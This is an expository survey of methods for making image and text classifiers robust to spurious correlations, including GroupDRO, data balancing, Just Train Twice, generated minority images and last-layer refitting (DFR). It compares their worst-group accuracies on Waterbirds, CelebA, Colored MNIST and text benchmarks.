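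TCRI's settings can be chosen without test data by taking the network whose two representations depend least on each other, as measured on held-out training images. With this rule, TCRI scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% on Colored MNIST when the test environment had 10%, 20% and 90% colour flips. Ordinary training, IRM and V-REx, with settings chosen by accuracy in the training environments, all scored about 72%, 73% and 10%. TCRI's worst result was much better than theirs, but guessing would score 50% in every environment, so stable accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network learned shapes.

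The experiments in which Salaudeen and Koyejo added a third training environment are more informative. Colour matched the label on 70% of the added images in one version and on 20% in the other. They used test data to choose all the settings. The table gives accuracy in the environment with 90% flips.

| Method | Two training environments | With 70% agreement added | With 20% agreement added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
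| Ordinary training | 26.5% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| IRM | 51.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| V-REx | 49.7% | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| GroupDRO | 26.0% | 36.4% | 71.4% |
| TCRI | 56.4% | 49.9% | 65.4% |

Colour's average accuracy across the training environments explains most of the pattern. Colour is right on 85% of the images in the two original training environments combined. Adding the environment with 70% agreement lowers this to 80%, so colour is still a better guide than shape. Adding the reversed environment lowers it to 63%, so shape becomes the better guide, even for ordinary training. GroupDRO benefits most from the reversed environment because any reliance on colour then raises the loss in at least one environment. Its accuracy comes within four points of the 75% ceiling.

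With the reversed environment, GroupDRO beat every invariance penalty in the table, including TCRI. IRM's result hardly changed. Its 51.0% with two environments is well below the 60% to 67% in the other experiments that used test data to choose settings, which suggests that IRM's result depends heavily on the network and how the settings were searched.

### Matched pairs instead of environments

A reversed environment shows directly that the label does not follow the colour. Pairs of images can show this with much less data. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use pairs that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same digit in red and in green. They make some pairs with image-editing software, which can turn a portrait of a woman into one of a man with the same hair colour. The pairs often make up less than 3% of the training data.

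The method compares how much each entry of the representation contributes to each class's score for the two images. It calculates this contribution by multiplying the entry by its weight for that class in the final layer. Comparing only the final scores would be less strict. If two entries contribute 2 and 1 to a class's score for the red digit but 1 and 2 for the green one, the score is 3 for both, although the network is using different features.

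Each round of training has two steps:

1. The first step reduces the difference between the contributions within each pair. Making all contributions identical would satisfy this trivially, so a second term keeps images with different labels at least a fixed distance apart.
2. The second step is ordinary training on the labels. If the network gives different answers within too many of the pairs, the method makes this step smaller than the first, so that the correction dominates.

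Earlier work on disentanglement also used pairs of images, but those pairs did not identify which attribute was spurious. In this method every pair does, so it doesn't need multiple environments or group labels. It also needs no training images that break the correlation, because the pairs supply the missing combinations. Surner and colleagues report that it works on Colored MNIST, CelebA and a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background.

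As with conditional independence, someone must know the spurious attribute in advance. The images in each pair must also not differ in any other way that matters. If the editing software shortened or darkened the hair whenever it changed a person's gender, the correction would also train the network to ignore hair length and darkness, and darkness helps distinguish blond hair from other hair.

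## Training for the group with the worst accuracy

When every training image is labelled for the spurious attribute, researchers can find the images that break the correlation without using environments or edited pairs. Ordinary training does little to improve accuracy on these images because they contribute so little to the average loss. Blond men, for example, are only 0.9% of CelebA's training images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019, instead minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss.

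### The largest loss instead of the average

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss in group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ the group's share of the training data. The two objectives are

$$\text{ordinary training: } \min_\theta \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \text{GroupDRO: } \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 2.0 on blond men and 0.1 on everybody else, and another has a loss of 0.2 on every group. Their average losses are 0.12 and 0.20, so ordinary training selects the first, which fails on blond men. GroupDRO selects the second because its highest group loss is 0.2, compared with 2.0 for the first.

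A simpler remedy is to keep the average loss but give every group the same total weight. In CelebA, each blond man then counts as much as 52 women who are not blond. Blonds make up half the weight within each gender, so hair colour and gender are no longer correlated in the training loss. Giving equal total weight to the two hair-colour labels requires no gender labels, but it does not remove the correlation.

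| Weighting | Blond among men | Blond among women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| Equal weight for each label | 10.6% | 64.6% |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | 50% |

With equal group weights, gender alone does not help predict hair colour. It also does not improve a prediction based on the hair itself, provided that blond hair looks the same on men and women.

Equal weights and GroupDRO give different models when some groups are harder than others. Equal weighting can leave a hard group with a high loss if this lowers the losses elsewhere by more. GroupDRO keeps shifting weight towards the hard group. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some fixed set of weights gives the GroupDRO solution, although finding those weights requires solving the GroupDRO problem. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so such weights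 may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, the largest loss is 0.6 with GroupDRO and 1.0 with any fixed weights.

### Two steps of GroupDRO

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates it during training. In its simplest form, one step works as follows.

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and pick a training image from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on this image and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
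3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the image, multiplied by the group's new weight.

The table shows two steps with an exaggerated step size of $\eta = 0.5$. The first image shows a blond man. The network gives only a 14% probability that he is blond, so the loss is 2.0. The second image shows a woman who is not blond. The network classifies her correctly with 90% confidence, so the loss is 0.1.

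| Weights | Blond men | Blond women | Men, not blond | Women, not blond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After the blond man | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| After the woman who is not blond | 0.471 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.182 |

The network's parameters move by 0.475 times the gradient for the man and by 0.182 times the gradient for the woman. Since the algorithm draws all groups equally often, the group weights settle only when every group that still has weight has the same average loss. A group whose loss stays lower gradually loses its weight. The extra bookkeeping changes the running time by less than 5%.

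### Why large networks also need regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 with GroupDRO at the usual settings, and on CelebA it did no better than ordinary training. They then tried to stop the network from fitting every training image, either by strengthening the penalty on large weights (to 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds) or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in training and at test.

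| Setting | Method | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | Ordinary | 100% | 60.0% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Usual | GroupDRO | 100% | 76.9% | 100% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Ordinary | 35.7% | 21.3% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty | GroupDRO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 7.1% | 6.7% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
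| Early stopping | GroupDRO | 74.2% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

At the usual settings, the network memorises the rare images, so the training loss is close to zero in every group. The largest group loss and the average loss are then both near their minimum, and GroupDRO has almost nothing to correct. When a network cannot fit every image, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Ordinary training leaves most of the errors in the rare group, whereas GroupDRO spreads them across groups. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds at the usual settings is an exception, perhaps because GroupDRO influences what the network learns before the losses approach zero.

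Even with the strong regularisation penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

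### Plain reweighting and subsampling

Sagawa and colleagues got 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA with GroupDRO after a wider search over settings, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for equal group weights. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found smaller differences in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Besides weighting, they tested subsampling, which discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

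They also used two text datasets. MNLI contains the sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions certain groups of people.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
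| Equal label weights | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Equal group weights | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Equal group sizes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| GroupDRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

GroupDRO was clearly better than simple balancing only on MNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because negation words appear in a small share of the sentence pairs. Discarding most of the data to remove such a mild correlation does more harm than good, while GroupDRO can correct for it without treating all groups equally.

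Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had got only 47.8% when they also chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy, but they searched fewer settings and did not vary the batch size. Much of the apparent benefit of group training in earlier comparisons may therefore come from poorly tuned ordinary training.

Subsampling depends less on tuning than weighting does. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 12 points for equal group weights and 10.3 points for GroupDRO, but by only 1.5 points for subsampling. Removing images can change a linear model's max-margin boundary, while reweighting them cannot. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error? (2022)* proves that balancing the groups by subsampling lowers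 a linear model's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails (extreme examples are fairly common). Large groups contain more of these extremes, so they have more influence on the boundary.

Weighting works more like subsampling if training stops early. In practice, weighting means drawing images from each group equally often. After as many draws as CelebA has training images, the network has trained on each blond man about 29 times but on only about 43% of the women who are not blond. With more draws, it eventually trains on all of them. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for GroupDRO.

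### Treating errors as the minority

Labelling the attribute on every training image is expensive, so some methods try to infer which images break the correlation. In 2021, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced Just Train Twice (JTT), which infers this from the mistakes of an ordinary network.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training images it gets wrong.
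3. Train a new network on the full training set with each of these images repeated many times.

If the network in step 1 relies on gender, it misclassifies many blond men. If it misclassified all 1,387 of them and JTT repeated each one 50 times, they would count as 69,350 images, about as many as the 66,874 men who are not blond. Learning from Failure (Nam et al., 2020) trains two networks together. It pushes the first to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, and gives an image more weight in the second network's loss when the first has a relatively high loss on it.

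Both methods rely on the biased network failing because of the spurious attribute. But it may also fail on blurred or mislabelled images, which JTT would then repeat 50 times. The length of step 1 matters too, because a network that has memorised the training set makes no mistakes for step 2 to collect.

The usual way to choose the settings is to measure worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. For CelebA, this means labelling gender on the 19,867 validation images instead of the 162,770 training images. Luo and colleagues compiled earlier CelebA results that show how much these labels matter.

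| Method | Worst-group accuracy with validation group labels | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Without the labels, both methods did worse than the 44.6% that Luo and colleagues got from ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues also found that results depended on the labels across their four datasets. Choosing models by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 19.7 points for JTT, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 15.6 for ordinary training. With group labels for tuning, JTT averaged 74.1% and ordinary training 73.5%. The validation labels therefore helped far more than JTT's repetition of misclassified examples, although JTT was 6.5 points better than ordinary training on CivilComments.

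Later methods depend less on group labels. XRM infers groups for GroupDRO to use and needs no group labels, even for tuning. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists XRM's scores as 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, close to those of GroupDRO with true groups. The comparison combines results from separate papers, so small differences between methods may come from different training procedures.

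### Penalising spurious directions in the representation

GroupDRO affects the representation only through the loss. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty, SCER, on how the final layer uses the representation. SCER averages the representations in each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and on land gives a spurious direction, and the difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction.

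Let $S$ measure how strongly the final layer's weights follow the spurious direction, multiplied by the size of the difference between backgrounds, and let $C$ be the same quantity for the core direction. In a simplified model with normally distributed representations, the error in the groups that break the correlation is

$$\Phi_N\left(\tfrac{1}{2}S - \tfrac{1}{2}C\right)$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $C = 3$ and $S = 1$, the error is 16% in these groups and 2% in the groups that follow the correlation. If $S$ falls to 0, it is 7% in all of them. SCER therefore adds a multiple of $S$ to the worst-group loss and subtracts a multiple of $C$.

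| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | SCER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Colored MNIST, 80% correlation | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Colored MNIST, 99% correlation | 8.5% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| Colored MNIST, one group missing | 9.7% | 44.1% | 59.6% |

The Waterbirds row overstates the benefit of SCER, because Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% with well-tuned GroupDRO. SCER's advantage is more convincing when a group is tiny or absent. GroupDRO can't give weight to a group with no images, but SCER can still estimate the difference between the two colours from images with the other label.

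The experiments support the method better than the theory does. Park and colleagues' definition takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the difference between two group averages, which can change the vector's direction. For example, (1, −1) becomes the perpendicular vector (1, 1). On Colored MNIST with 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either term alone, and 72.8% with both.

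Medina and colleagues also use attribute labels to change what the network relies on. Their method, eX2L, trains one classifier for the label and another for the spurious attribute, makes a heat map of the image regions each one uses, and penalises overlap between the two maps. The best of five versions reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.6% on Colored MNIST and 87.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.8% and 86.0% for GroupDRO. The gain on Colored MNIST is hard to explain by the classifiers using separate regions, since shape and colour share the same pixels. Medina and colleagues also found that the method still needs equal sampling of the groups.

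### Generating the missing images

Repeating the same 56 images of waterbirds on land adds no new examples. Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, generates new images of rare groups without using group labels in training or tuning.

1. Within each class, it clusters the images using CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Images of waterbirds on land tend to end up in different clusters from waterbirds on water.
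2. It fine-tunes an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce images of each cluster on request, and merges clusters that turn out to be nearly the same.
3. It generates as many images as the training set contains, most of them from the smallest clusters, and trains a classifier on the real and generated images together.
4. It generates a smaller set with equal numbers from each merged cluster and uses it to retrain only the final layer.

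On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues estimate that step 3 raised the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 21.6% and the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. The full method reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

| Training images | Final layer retrained on generated images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
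| Real only | No | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Real and untargeted generated | No | 70.5% | 44.1% |
| Real and targeted generated | No | 77.5% | 49.8% |
| Real only | Yes | 85.9% | 79.5% |
| Real and targeted generated | Yes | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from step 4. Generated images help in step 3 only if they come from rare clusters, and even then they add only about five points before the final layer is retrained. SAGE also depends on the spurious attribute being visible enough for CLIP to sort images by it. X-rays with a subtle hospital marking, for example, might not form their own cluster.

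### When the minority itself changes

All these methods assume that a rare group will look the same in use as it did in training. Jo, Kim and Chae tested this assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) by changing only the smallest group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses at test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds at test. In Colored MNIST, Jo and colleagues rotated the rare group's digits by 90 degrees at test.

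Their own method extends GroupDRO to allow for such changes. An ambiguity set is the collection of distributions that a model has to prepare for. GroupDRO's set contains every mixture of the training groups. The hierarchical set also lets the images inside each group change, by letting each representation move a short distance:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{\|z' - \Phi(x)\| \leq \epsilon_g} \ell(z', y)\Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

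For each image, the algorithm moves the representation up to a distance $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then takes a GroupDRO step on the result. The allowed distance is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. With two classes and a linear final layer, the move can lower the correct class's lead over the other class by at most $\epsilon_g$ times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The method therefore requires a wider margin for smaller groups.

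| Dataset | Smallest group at test | GroupDRO | Hierarchical sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | As in training | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | Blond men with glasses | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | As in training | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds | Seabirds on land | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Colored MNIST | As in training | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Colored MNIST | Rotated digits | 65.9% | 71.8% |

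GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by almost 30 points when the men in that group wore glasses, even though glasses do not change hair colour. Its average accuracy hardly moved, from 92.6% to 92.4%. Some of the fall may come from these men being harder to classify anyway, for example if they are older and have paler hair. But the hierarchical method did 12 points better on the same test, so at least part of the fall was avoidable. It still lost 18 points, and it can only help with changes that move the representation by a distance similar to the one allowed in training.

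### Naming the right groups

GroupDRO's guarantee covers any change in the proportions of the named groups, as long as the mix of images within each group stays the same. It does not cover changes in the proportions of smaller groups inside them. A model that is 89.3% accurate on blond men could be wrong about every member of a subgroup that makes up 10.7% of them. If that subgroup became the whole group, accuracy on blond men would fall to zero, even with no new kind of image.

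Defining groups by more attributes helps only up to a point, because each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Using all forty of CelebA's attributes would create about a trillion groups for 162,770 training images, so nearly every group would be empty.

GroupDRO can still help when the groups are not defined by exactly the right attributes, however. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four attributes that were not the source of the problem, such as smiling and eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Lipstick is a good substitute for gender in photographs of celebrities, so the result shows that a close proxy can work. It is weaker evidence that the method would work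 when nobody has thought of the relevant attribute and no named attribute resembles it.

### What group training changes inside the network

The weighted gradients reach both the encoder and the final layer, so GroupDRO can change either. But its objective does not directly penalize the encoder for recording the spurious attribute. If the final layer puts zero weight on the entries that record the background, the loss in every group is the same as if those entries did not exist. The penalties on conditional mutual information, by contrast, directly constrain what the representation records.

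In Park and colleagues' plots of Waterbirds representations, the images cluster mainly by background after ordinary training. After training with GroupDRO, they cluster more by type of bird, but the two backgrounds remain visibly separate within each type. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, so they can show that information about the background remains but not how much the classifier uses it.

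Another way to separate the two effects is to retrain the final layer on balanced data and check whether differences between encoders remain. Wang and colleagues did this on Waterbirds with four versions of their own training method, which use invariance penalties or inferred groups in different ways. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before retraining and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. Nearly all of the difference between the versions therefore came from how the final layer used the representation. None of the versions was GroupDRO, so this is indirect evidence about what GroupDRO does.

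Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison for their generated images, retraining the final layer on the same real validation images each time. Adding generated images to the encoder's training improved the result by only 0.6 points on Waterbirds, within random variation, but by 18.5 points on CelebA. The encoder may have improved more on CelebA, but their simplified retraining procedure was also unreliable there. With an encoder trained only on real images, the simplified procedure reached 62.8%, whereas the original, which averages over several balanced subsets, reached 88.3%.

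## Representations that already contain the right features

A classifier may mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds because its encoder discards the bird's shape, or because the encoder keeps the shape but the final layer gives more weight to the background. Suppose one entry of the representation is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, another is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 1.5. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier calls it a landbird. Changing the second weight to 0 corrects the mistake without changing the encoder.

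### A linear test of frozen features

To find out which fault a network has, researchers freeze its encoder's parameters and fit a new linear classifier to the representations. They fit it on images in which the spurious attribute does not predict the label, usually equal numbers from every group. If the new classifier does well in every group, the representation contains the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses worst-group accuracy after this step to measure the quality of a representation.

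A representation with a low score may still contain the feature, but in a form that no linear layer can extract, or there may be too few images to find it among the 2,048 entries. A representation with a high score may also still encode the spurious attribute, so Izmailov and colleagues check for it by fitting a second linear classifier that predicts the attribute instead of the label.

A high score also does not prove that the network learned the feature from its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images made of two halves. They trained networks on only the upper half, a handwritten 0 or 1, then refitted the final layer to classify the lower half, which the encoder had never seen. The networks distinguished 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy and coats from dresses with 92.1%, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. Features that detect the strokes of one digit evidently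 help with other simple shapes, so without a control of this kind, a score of 90% is weak evidence that the network learned the feature during training.

### What ordinary training records

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations. They tested the networks on the usual composite images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

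| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that saw no exceptions to the correlation in training recognised the birds almost perfectly once the backgrounds were removed. The result was similar when the background was the label and the bird was the spurious attribute. With a perfect correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on the usual images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The network in the last row of the table had never seen a background, so it could not have learned a correlation with one, but it still lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared. The low accuracies in the first column may therefore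 not be due entirely to learned correlations.

In these networks, the score for a whole image is close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, much as in the example with weights of 1 and 1.5.

These networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so they may have learned features of birds before training on Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from random starting weights. One test used a version of Colored MNIST with five labels, each covering two digits that usually appeared in that label's colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the final layer on images with random colours.

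| Share of digits with their label's usual colour | Ordinary training | Final layer refitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, ordinary training reached 94.5%. The encoder therefore loses little until exceptions become very rare, while the predictions deteriorate much earlier.

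The two-part images, with the lower half as the core feature, give a better idea of where the limit lies because they include a control. When the upper digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the refitted networks beat the control on all three kinds of lower half. When the upper digit always matched, the networks clearly beat the control only on 7s and 9s, by 99% to 92%. For cars and trucks, when a much simpler feature was perfectly correlated with the label, the encoder captured little more of the core feature than the control did. Shah and colleagues' experiments on simplicity bias also used perfect correlations, so the two sets of results are compatible.

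### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the test into a training method, deep feature reweighting (DFR).

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the representations of held-out images whose groups are known. Rescale each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others.
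4. Fit a logistic regression to these representations, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different draws, and average the weights.

The penalty in step 4 sets many weights to exactly zero. This matters because Waterbirds supplies only about 500 images for fitting 2,048 weights. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune in the second stage.

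| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR roughly matches GroupDRO but needs group labels only for the validation images. It did less well on MNLI's sentence pairs, where its worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 77.7% for GroupDRO and 65.9% for ordinary training.

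The images in step 2 should be new to the encoder. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer on balanced images from the encoder's own training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they removed all the blond men from the encoder's training data and used them only for the refit. An encoder represents rare images it has trained on differently from new images of the same kind, so a final layer fitted to the training images does not transfer to new ones.

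The small balanced set is large enough to correct one layer but not to train a whole network. Retraining the last block of layers on it gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, while retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%.

### Architecture and pretraining matter more than the training method

If ordinary encoders are this good, group training may improve little besides the final layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to encoders from different training methods. On Waterbirds, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, while GroupDRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no group training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the refit. GroupDRO's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from how the final layer weights the features.

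The choice of network and its pretraining had a much larger effect. Izmailov and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between a network's accuracy on data like its training data and its worst-group accuracy after the refit. Using ordinary training and DFR with ConvNeXt, a newer architecture than ResNet, they reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Strong regularisation, which GroupDRO needs, did little to improve the encoder on most of the datasets.

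Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much the ImageNet stage contributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR.

| How the encoder was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, too few to learn the shapes of birds from scratch. Most of the features DFR uses there were already in the network before it was trained on any correlated labels, so Waterbirds is weak evidence that ordinary training learns core features despite a correlation. CelebA, with 162,770 images, is much better evidence, because an encoder trained only on CelebA comes within about three points of the best result.

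### Problems with refitting only the final layer

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In training, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto other malignant images to create the missing group for refitting and testing.

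| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The reported worst-group improvement, from 64.4% to 85.8%, is for the group where ordinary training did worst. By the usual definition, the worst group after DFR is the benign lesions without a patch, and the improvement is only 13 points. The refitted classifier misses far fewer cancers, but it raises a false alarm on 22% of those benign lesions, up from 6%.

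The figures also leave it unclear what DFR corrected. The ordinary network was almost equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch. If it had taken a patch as proof that a lesion was benign, it should have done much worse on those with one. It may have missed cancers mainly because benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. After the refit, accuracy on malignant lesions differs by 13 points depending on whether there is a patch, possibly because pasted patches look different from real ones and only malignant images have pasted ones.

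Le and colleagues also looked at heat maps for single entries of the representation. Some entries responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. Still others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these. A final layer can subtract the patch's influence from a mixed entry only if other entries record that influence separately. These are selected examples, and Le and colleagues caution that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

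Refitting only the final layer is less effective at reducing ImageNet classifiers' reliance on texture. When an image has the texture of one object and the shape of another, these classifiers tend to classify it by texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the final layer on ImageNet images whose texture had been replaced by painting styles. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, which suggests that much of the problem in this case lies in the encoder.

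How the first training stage balances labels also matters. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared ways of giving two labels equal influence when one is rarer. On CelebA, drawing the rare label more often or giving it more weight in the loss helped at first. With long training, worst-group accuracy fell to about what it was without balancing, probably because the network memorised the few blond men it saw so often. Discarding images with the common label avoided this drop on CelebA, where it raised the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds it hurt performance, because it cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

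LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger pretrained networks usually did better on the worst-performing group, but only with suitable balancing. Within each label, the rarer group's representations varied more along their main direction than the common group's, which may make the rarer group harder to separate.

These comparisons concern whole networks before any refit, so they do not contradict Izmailov and colleagues, who saw similar deterioration with reweighted losses but found that DFR removed most of the differences. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar narrowing across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it.

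The most practical objection to DFR is that it needs balanced images with group labels, so somebody has to know the spurious attribute and find examples that break the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every competing method uses such labels to choose its settings, and that anyone who has them should also use them to fit the model. This addresses whether the comparison with other methods is fair, but it does not help a developer who does not know the spurious attribute.

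### Encoders that never saw the correlated labels

Another approach is to freeze an encoder already trained on a huge, varied collection of images. The DINOv2 encoders learned from images without any labels, while CLIP and its open counterpart OpenCLIP learned from images paired with text. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, tested these encoders on Waterbirds with a linear final layer, fitted either to the ordinary training set or by DFR's second stage. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

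| Frozen encoder | Parameters | Fitted to the training set | Refitted on balanced images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 21 million | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 86 million | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 300 million | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 69.2% | – |

Only the final layer, not the encoder, can learn the link between these labels and backgrounds from Waterbirds. With the smallest DINOv2 encoder, the result is about as bad as ordinary training of a whole ResNet-50. The largest gets 92.8% without any group labels, matching DFR's 2022 result with a ResNet-50. With better features for birds, the final layer apparently relies less on the background.

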